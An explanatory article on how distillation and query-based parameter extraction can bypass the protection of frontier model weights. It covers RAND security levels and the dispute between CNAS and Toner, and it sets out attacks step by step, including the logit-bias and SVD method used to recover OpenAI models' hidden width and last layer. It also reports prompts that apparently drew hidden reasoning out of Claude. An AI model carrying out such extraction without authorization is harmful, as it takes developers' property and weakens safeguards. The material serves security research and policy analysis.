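# Distillation and query-based extraction as a way around the protection of AI model weights

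## What are model weights, and why might guarding them not be enough?

The weights of an AI model, also known as its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. The weights are stored together as a file. Helen Toner, who heads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, put the file of a leading model at several terabytes, which makes stealing it "non-trivial but possible" (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it.

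Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, therefore treat the weights as the property most in need of protection. They do so for both commercial and safety reasons. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND explained the safety reasons in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). A developer can monitor what its customers do and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But a thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can train it to stop refusing.

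Yet the same companies make money by selling what the weights produce. They do this mostly through an API, an interface that lets customers send prompts and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A rival can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them. If that works well enough, the rival can copy much of what the model does without ever obtaining its weights, however well they are guarded.

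### How a model produces text, and how developers train it

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words; three English words come to about four tokens. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

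Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a prompt ends in "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are roughly 87%, 12% and 2%. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

An API customer usually sees little beyond the chosen tokens, though some APIs also report probabilities for some tokens. Many recent models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, but developers typically hide the full trace from customers.

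*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model processes enormous collections of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training refines it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates high-quality example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts difficult tasks and receives a reward for success, which strengthens the strategies that worked. A well fine-tuned model solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from. Developers can use answers from a stronger model at any of these stages.

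### What distillation is

The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. These three Google researchers had no rivals in mind. Their trouble was that the most accurate systems of the day, often many models with their predictions averaged, were too slow and costly to serve to large numbers of users. They wanted to move what the big system knew into a small one. (The idea was older than the name: the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists a 2006 method called model compression among its forerunners.)

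Hinton and colleagues trained the small model, the student, on the probabilities that the large model, the teacher, assigned to every possible answer. These probabilities carry much more information than the correct answer alone. In their example, an image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. The ratio between two wrong answers reveals something about how the teacher generalises. To give such small probabilities more influence in training, they raised the temperature. At $T = 4$ the three tokens above would get about 51%, 31% and 19%, which makes the ranking of the less likely tokens easy to see.

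In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74.

The paper also has a remark that matters more here than the digits do. People tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, Hinton and colleagues wrote, and this makes it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change of form. They proposed to think of it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view two models with entirely different weights can know the same things. A lock on the parameter values is then no lock on the mapping, which is the very thing customers pay to use. (They do only get to see it at the points they ask about, and a frontier model has a great many points.)

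The term "distillation" has since taken on a looser meaning. Toner told the senators that, for a language model, it now often means just prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, also includes training on reasoning traces where a distiller can get them, and using a frontier model as a judge to score a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS adds cleaning training data. All of these fit a broad definition of distillation as training a student on a teacher's outputs, whether those outputs are essays, code or grades. The stricter procedure, in which a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, is called logit distillation.

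Most distillation is legitimate. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised work from adversarial distillation. A company distilling its own model can use the model's internal probabilities and even its activations, the intermediate values inside the network, while an outsider has only the outputs. Training on those outputs often breaks the terms of service. CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary. That definition suits a paper on competition with China, but the distiller's level of access matters more to the security of weights than its location.

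### How it differs from extraction and theft

Distillation does not reveal the teacher model's weights, so the teacher remains what Sokhansanj calls a black box. The student model has its own weights, which may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement.

In parameter extraction, the attacker chooses queries whose answers make it possible to compute some or all of the model's actual weights. Every answer carries some information about the weights, so in principle enough answers would reveal them. "Query-based extraction" covers both parameter extraction and distillation through an API. Weight theft means copying the weight file itself, through a break-in, a bribed employee or some other security lapse.

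The standard work on theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written for RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, covers attacks through the API. Its list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights includes "model extraction" and "model distillation". The team asked experts how likely an attacker was to succeed with each against an ordinary technology company with basic security. For a top-priority operation by a leading state, extraction and distillation both scored 3 out of 5, meaning a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. For criminal syndicates and insiders, distillation scored 2 and extraction 1.

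These scores are weak evidence today. The experts agreed that they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI, and their views of extraction ranged from thinking it very easy to thinking it obviously infeasible. The scale also measures only whether an attack helps someone towards the weights, not how good a distilled student model would be.

### Security levels and capability thresholds

The same RAND study introduced the five security levels that the field commonly uses as a standard. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop.

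| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
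| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

The attackers' assumed budgets range from $1,000 for a single operation at the lowest security level (SL1) to $1 billion at the highest (SL5). Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND (2024) calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also words its claim more weakly for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, than for SL1 to SL4, where a system "can likely thwart" them.

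In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, partly because a commercial model has to be available online around the clock, which limits how far anyone can isolate the machines that hold it. A later RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes running models in a heavily partitioned facility that developers could build now from proven technology. But the facility's limited connectivity and fixed software restrict general use, including commercial service to the public, and the study recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

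The levels describe attackers and leave open which models need which protection. That link comes from capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, demands stronger safeguards. The developer tests a new model, say for how much it helps a novice towards a biological weapon. If the result stays below the threshold, existing security will do. If it crosses, the policy calls for protection in proportion to the risk, and often names the class of attacker that the weights must be safe from. (The companies' frameworks differ in their wording.)

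A rule of this kind is based on the assumption that keeping the file safe keeps the ability contained. Nevo and colleagues took care to list "whether comparable capabilities are already available through other means" among the considerations for choosing a level. Distillation is one such means if it works well.

RAND's levels give the API a little protection, because from SL3 upwards they include limits on how many answers one set of credentials can draw. A determined distiller can get around these limits through proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which resell access to a model and hide who is asking. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in parallel.

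### Three versions of the claim

The worry about distillation comes in different strengths, and they call for different evidence.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, would make weight security pointless only if every attacker worth worrying about could use it in place of theft. Their students would have to come close to the teacher in the abilities that made it dangerous, and do so quickly and cheaply enough that nobody would bother to steal the weights. A large AI company has the chips and staff to train a student, but a criminal group may not. A stolen file is worth far more to such a group because it provides what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls "immediate, deployable capability". Distillation also can't replace theft when a developer keeps its model in-house, because outsiders have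 no answers to collect.

A more moderate version is that distillation lowers the value of weight security. Suppose a student model matches most of its teacher's capability within some months. A thief who took the teacher's weights would still gain the remaining capability, and sooner, so security protects that difference instead of the whole model. The difference might be large for one skill and negligible for another. Anyone who accepts this version has to estimate the difference before deciding how much an expensive security level is worth.

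The mildest version of the argument is that protecting the weights matters as much as ever, but distillation opens a second route, so developers need to guard the API as well. This version requires only that distillation transfer something useful.

American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from hackers and insiders, but CNAS warns that distillation "circumvents these defenses" because it needs no access to the weights. CNAS argues that training on American models' answers lets Chinese developers make faster and larger gains than they could alone, while using less of their own scarce computing power. Other Chinese developers can then distil from the improved models. This shortens the capability lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader already has. CNAS does not call weight security pointless, and its argument requires only that guarding the weights is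 not enough by itself.

Toner, however, told the Senate committee that distillation works only as one part of a larger training effort and "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, especially creating training data. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, and warned that a narrow focus on it could draw attention away from intrusions and insiders. Her testimony counts heavily against the strongest version of the claim but less against the moderate one, because a rival that has already skipped several phases of the work has less to gain from stealing the weights.

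The two statements conflict less than their tone suggests. CNAS is describing a way to get around the defences, and Toner is describing how much a rival can gain by using it. They differ on the size of the benefit, which neither has measured. Toner says that public information does not settle the matter. CNAS infers a large benefit from the firms' behaviour, arguing that if distillation were not helping them in such a competitive market, using it would be "a remarkable strategic error". That is decent evidence that the firms gain something, but weak evidence of how much. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data.

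## Can the weights themselves be computed from a model's answers?

Distillation trains a student model, with its own weights, to imitate a teacher. Parameter extraction is an attempt to calculate the teacher's weights from its answers. If it worked on a frontier model, an attacker could buy ordinary customer access and obtain the same weights that a thief would have copied. It works on small models, and in 2024 it worked on a single layer of some commercial language models, but nobody has published a way to extract all the weights of such a model.

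### Small models and simple algebra

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the kinds of model that Amazon and other companies then hosted for paying customers. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability $p$. The squeezing follows a known formula, so an attacker can undo it. Each answer then becomes a linear equation:

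$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

The attacker chose the $x$ values and can work out the left-hand side from the answer. That leaves $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$ as unknowns, so $d+1$ queries will almost always do. On Amazon's service the team copied a digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (They had trained the victim models themselves, in their own accounts.)

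A provider can respond by returning only a label, such as "seven", without the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why kinks give a neural network away

Neural networks are harder to solve because they stack many layers, with a nonlinear step after each. In many networks that step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU to the total. The network's output therefore consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever some neuron's total crosses zero.

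Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\max(2x_1+5x_2-4,\;0)$$

The output stays at zero until the sum inside the brackets turns positive. After that it rises by 6 for each unit of $x_1$ and by 15 for each unit of $x_2$. An attacker who finds the kink and measures the change in slope in both directions learns that the incoming weights have a ratio of 6 to 15, or 2 to 5. The position of the kink then gives the constant on the same scale. The scale stays unknown but doesn't affect the copy's output, because doubling the incoming weights and the constant while halving the outgoing weight gives the same function.

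Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this idea to attack deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They search for inputs that put exactly one neuron at its kink and measure the slopes there to recover the first layer neuron by neuron. Once they know that layer, they can remove its effect and start on the next. They recovered a digit-recognition network of 100,480 parameters in under an hour, with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004.

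The change in slope at a kink doesn't show whether a neuron switches on or off as the input crosses it, because a neuron and its mirror image produce the same change. The attacker can't just look for the flat side, since other neurons add slopes of their own. Trying every combination of on and off takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a method that runs in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They used it on a network of 1.2 million parameters, the largest complete recovery that Shi and Fu (2026) mention in their review of earlier attacks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has about 146,000 times as many parameters.

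Hiding the numerical output doesn't fully protect a small network either. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) recovered networks from labels alone, taking several hours on one processor core for 100,000 parameters. A follow-up, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented a faster method, but it may not run in polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out that the attacker has to find inputs where each neuron switches between on and off. Some neurons are almost always on, and finding such inputs for them becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Ignoring even one of these neurons leaves an error in the copy. *Normal Alignment* (2026) has since improved the step that determines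 the neurons' signs, which is a separate problem from finding where the rarely switching neurons switch.

### The last layer of a language model

These attacks don't work on commercial chatbots. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives several reasons. A language model accepts tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by a millionth to measure a slope. Modern models also use smooth functions where older networks had ReLUs, contain parts that the earlier attacks can't handle, return numbers of limited precision, and are far larger. The attack in the paper therefore starts with the last layer instead of the first.

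By the time a prompt reaches that layer, the model has condensed it into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state. The number $h$ is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the hidden state $g(p)$ of a prompt $p$ gives the logits:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. So each answer is a list of 32,000 logits that can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

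A toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of two illustrates this. Three prompts, A, B and C, produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of $W$ (secret) | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| sofa | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| roof | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bed | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| floor | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of logits. In every row, the logit for C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A, so the third prompt adds no new information. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of columns A and B. Since only two columns are independent, the attacker can infer that the hidden width is two.

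To count the independent columns among thousands, the attacker can use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. For the three columns above, the singular values are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors in a real model make the surplus values tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues count the values before the sharpest drop. They tested this on six open models, whose widths they could check, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 because the model uses only 757 of its nominal 768 dimensions.

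The same calculation nearly gives away the layer. Put columns A and B side by side, and the result is $W$ multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden states. The attacker knows the product but neither factor. In general, the method recovers

$$\tilde{W} = W\,G$$

where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. More queries can't remove this uncertainty entirely, since a model with $WG$ as its last layer and correspondingly altered hidden states could give exactly the same answers. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, and an attacker can use this to narrow $G$ down to a rotation (or a reflection). But the computing time for that refinement grows with the sixth power of $h$, and Carlini and colleagues tried it only on a model with 14 million parameters. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains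 why logits alone can never reveal the rotation.

### Getting logits out of an API

The team knew of no provider that returned complete lists of logits. But OpenAI's API reported the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" to tokens of their choice, for instance to block a word. Customers could combine these two features to work out the complete list of logits.

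The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, $R$. The softmax divides all five by the same total, and this total cancels out when the attacker subtracts one log probability $y$ from another:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query reveals four logits relative to $R$. The attacker repeats this across the vocabulary, then moves on to the next prompt. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

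| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 (under 2 million queries) | $4 (under 20 million queries) |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 (under 4 million) | $12 (under 40 million) |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 (under 4 million) | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 (under 40 million) | $2,000 (estimate) |
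| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 (under 40 million) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team extracted the last layer from only two models, ada and babbage. After they allowed for the unknown matrix $G$, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights in their tests on open models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Their best guess for the width was still 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would have inflated the count. They then inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters,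 as most known models of that width do. This estimate depends on their guess about the width, and they say the total number of parameters could be much higher.

Their other result may be more useful to a rival than the matrix. In the toy model, the logit for "roof" is always the sum of those for "mat" and "sofa", and the logits for "bed" and "floor" follow from the same pair. Someone who has collected enough complete answers from a real model can likewise query roughly $h$ tokens for each new prompt and calculate the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the API calls needed for a complete set of probabilities from 20,000 to 800. Logit distillation trains on these complete sets, but each one provides training data for only a single token, so 800 calls is still very inefficient.

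Carlini's team warned the providers in December 2023, and the providers reacted before the results came out. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities that customers see. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't exposed.

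These changes increased the number of queries the attack needs but did not prevent it. An attacker can still raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias required shows how far that token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the changes. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering the features that such a search needs. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias altogether would work, but it would take away a feature that customers use for legitimate purposes. Adding noise to the logits is another option, though it protects the matrix better than the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in step with the noise, but the width could still be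 determined even when the noise was as large as the logits.

### How much of the model is that?

The largest version of GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a hidden width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters. Its last layer contains 50,257 × 12,288, or about 0.62 billion, weights, which is 0.35% of the model. An attacker using the basic method would recover even these weights only up to an unknown matrix $G$ of 12,288 × 12,288 entries, or about 151 million numbers. The last layer's share also tends to shrink as models get wider, because its number of weights grows in proportion to the width, while the number in each inner layer grows roughly with the square of the width.

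Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, which can't generate text on its own. They showed, as they had intended, that someone could extract at least some exact parameters from a commercial model.

### What keeps the other layers hidden

The column method works because the last layer is linear. An attacker sees the effects of the layer below it only after a nonlinear step, and the team's blog post says that "even a single non-linearity would break the attack". Recovering the weights of deeper layers therefore requires a new method.

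Researchers have made progress on the inner parts of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but by assuming access that API customers don't have. A transformer alternates between attention, which lets each token draw on others in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's numbers separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a simple attention unit of width $d$ with about $d^2$ queries. Inputs of length one reveal how the unit turns its input into an output. With inputs of length two, the softmax becomes the same squeezing function as in logistic regression, and the attacker can invert it to get linear equations, much as Tramèr's team did. However, the proof assumes that the attacker can feed in any numbers and read a numerical output. Real models also run several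 attention units, or "heads", side by side, and different sets of weights for these heads can produce identical answers.

Researchers have also extracted information about the weights of feed-forward blocks. The functions in these blocks are smooth, without kinks, and their curvature depends on the weights. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used 8,193 queries to recover the approximate directions of the first-layer weights in a block of a small image classifier. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as it had with its own block on more than 92% of images.

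Shi and Fu then tried their method on feed-forward blocks from small Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models. The full procedure took about 28 million queries to cover only 128 of the outputs of a typical Qwen block. The typical error was well below 1% in high-precision arithmetic. But they sent inputs straight into the block and read its outputs directly. An API customer can do neither, because other layers come before and after the block. They write that working out a block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved".

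Roughly speaking, researchers in late 2026 can compute the weights of single blocks in models with around a billion parameters if they can query the blocks directly. If they can query only the whole model, they can get no further than the last layer. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) tried to recover deep networks layer by layer, but its method also needed hidden activations and some of the true weights. When a system exposes its internal values, the protection can fail. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on a privacy protocol that shows participants these values in scrambled order. The attacker can compute the weights by inverting a matrix.

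Limited numerical precision is another obstacle. To measure a slope, an attacker subtracts two nearly equal outputs, and rounding can erase the difference. The attack of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed 64-bit arithmetic, while commercial models commonly run on 16 bits or fewer. When Shi and Fu lowered the precision, the typical error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of their copies matched every stored weight. Rounding is not a dependable defence, though. Hasan and Vassilev found that it spoiled their attack only until they chose a different step size for measuring the curvature, and Carlini and colleagues could still find a LLaMA model's width when its weights were stored in 4 bits.

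Most customers receive sampled text and no logits, which reduces what they can learn from each query. Carlini and colleagues note that a one-token answer from a vocabulary of $l$ tokens can carry at most $\log_2 l$ bits of information. For GPT-3 that is 15.6 bits. If each of its 175 billion weights holds 16 bits, an exact copy would take at least about 180 billion tokens of answers, or slightly more than one per weight. The real number would be far higher, since most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict and so reveal little. This lower limit doesn't prove that extraction is impossible. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute the weights from those tokens. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery "impractical for billion-parameter models", and the work of 2026 has not changed that.

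Khilar argues that a better technique would not be enough to recover the weights below the last layer. In a toy network whose inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without altering any output, so no set of queries could determine them. This rules out an exact copy but gives a developer little protection, because a rival doesn't need weights that never affect an answer. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction adds anything to the threat that distillation already poses. On the published evidence, it adds very little for frontier models.

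## How does a model learn from another model's outputs?

During training, a formula called the loss measures how far a model's prediction of the next token is from a target, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. In distillation, another model, called the teacher, supplies the target. The losses a developer can use depend on whether the developer sees the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

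### Two loss functions

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the teacher gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's probability for the same token, both at temperature $T$. The loss for logit distillation is then

$$L_{\text{logit}} = T^2\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. A high temperature weakens the corrections, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for this. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$ instead. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the two formulas differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either trains the student in the same way.

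An API customer can't calculate this loss, because it needs all the $p_i$. The customer can instead treat the teacher's text as if it were the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss is large wherever the student gave the teacher's next token a low probability. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from closed models, calls it the dominant approach.

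This example uses the prompt "The cat sat on the" and the teacher's probabilities from earlier. The student gives "roof" too high a probability. At a temperature of 1, training raises or lowers each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The last two columns give that difference in percentage points.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full probabilities | Push if the teacher wrote "mat" |
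|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 87% | 70% | +17 | +30 |
| sofa | 12% | 5% | +7 | −5 |
| roof | 2% | 25% | −23 | −25 |

Training on this text pushes the student's probability for "sofa" down, although the teacher's is more than twice as high. In about one answer in eight, the teacher will write "sofa" and the text will push the probability up. Over many answers the pushes average out to those in the fourth column, which is why *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model training as a service, says that sampled text arrives at the same objective. But a customer would need about 1,500 answers to this one prompt to estimate the probability of "roof" to within about a fifth. Distillers instead collect answers to many different prompts and rely on the student to generalise across similar ones.

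The small probabilities can matter a great deal. Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of a 3 from the data they used for distillation, but the student still learned from the teacher's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3. After the team corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test.

Any model can train on any other model's text, which gives text a practical advantage over probabilities. Lambert notes that comparing probabilities often requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If one model treats "sofa" as a single token and the other as two, their probabilities don't line up.

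### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS distinguishes four ways in which a developer can use a stronger model's outputs.

| Use | What the stronger model does | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Writes new tasks, scenarios and solutions | Pre-training and SFT |
| Reasoning traces | Writes out the steps that lead to an answer | Pre-training and SFT |
| Data cleaning | Finds duplicates, junk and faulty reasoning in existing data | Pre-training and SFT |
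| Grading | Judges the student's attempts and so determines the reward | RL |

Synthetic datasets have grown much larger. In his textbook, Lambert puts Alpaca, a set of model-written answers from 2023, at around 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025, at around 10 billion. He thinks strong models now write better training answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

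In data cleaning, the student may never train on a sentence the teacher generated. Lambert's essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), in his newsletter Interconnects, describes much of today's distillation as work of this kind. Developers use many of a model's tokens to refine data they already have. It can also be hard to say where distillation ends. In a later essay, *The distillation panic* (2026), Lambert imagines a developer who uses GPT outputs to train a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, then trains a third model on that text. He leaves open whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT.

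In grading, unlike the other three uses, the student learns from its own attempts rather than by imitation. The teacher's grades determine which attempts training reinforces. Some tasks hardly need a teacher to grade them. CNAS notes that checking "1 + 2 = 3" is easy, but judging whether someone has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything takes a very capable model.

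### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204. A student trained on only the question and this answer learns to write "204" after that question, which won't help it much with other problems. A reasoning trace for the same problem may run to thousands of tokens, and it shows which method the teacher chose, how it carried out the calculation and how it checked the result. The student receives a correction at every token of the trace.

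A trace also saves the student from having to search for a working strategy itself. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power on this search, and that once one model has found a strategy, another can learn it with far less computation. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has to write about 100 solutions to get one success to learn from. A distiller can instead buy a successful solution from a model that has already learned to solve such problems.

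Many American developers hide their models' reasoning traces to make distillation harder, according to CNAS. Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces, and Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation. Some developers provide a summary instead, which lets customers follow the argument but leaves out most of the individual steps that a student model would train on.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't fully prevent others from copying its reasoning. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of manipulating its API into revealing hidden traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These explanations may be less useful than the original traces because they can leave out the model's mistakes and how it corrected them.

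### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's text has a weakness called exposure bias. The student is trained only on text that the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue its own text. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

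A result from robotics and game-playing research, explained in Lambert's textbook, shows how quickly a student's errors can accumulate. If the student departs from its teacher with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $L$ steps, the total error can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$. If the student instead practises on its own attempts and the teacher corrects them, the growth can fall to $\epsilon L$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a solution of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the total is 1,000 errors in the first case and one in the second. Lambert warns that this is only an analogy for language models, because they learn whole sets of probabilities instead of single right moves.

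On-policy distillation applies the same idea. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the way a model chooses its next action.) The student writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. Each token $y_t$ then earns a reward:

$$r_t = \log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$$

In the cat example, a student that writes "roof" gets a reward of about −2.8, and one that writes "sofa" gets about +0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt, without showing where it went wrong. Thinking Machines compares this to playing chess without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token the student writes, as a coach might grade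 every move a beginner makes.

In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from everything before it.

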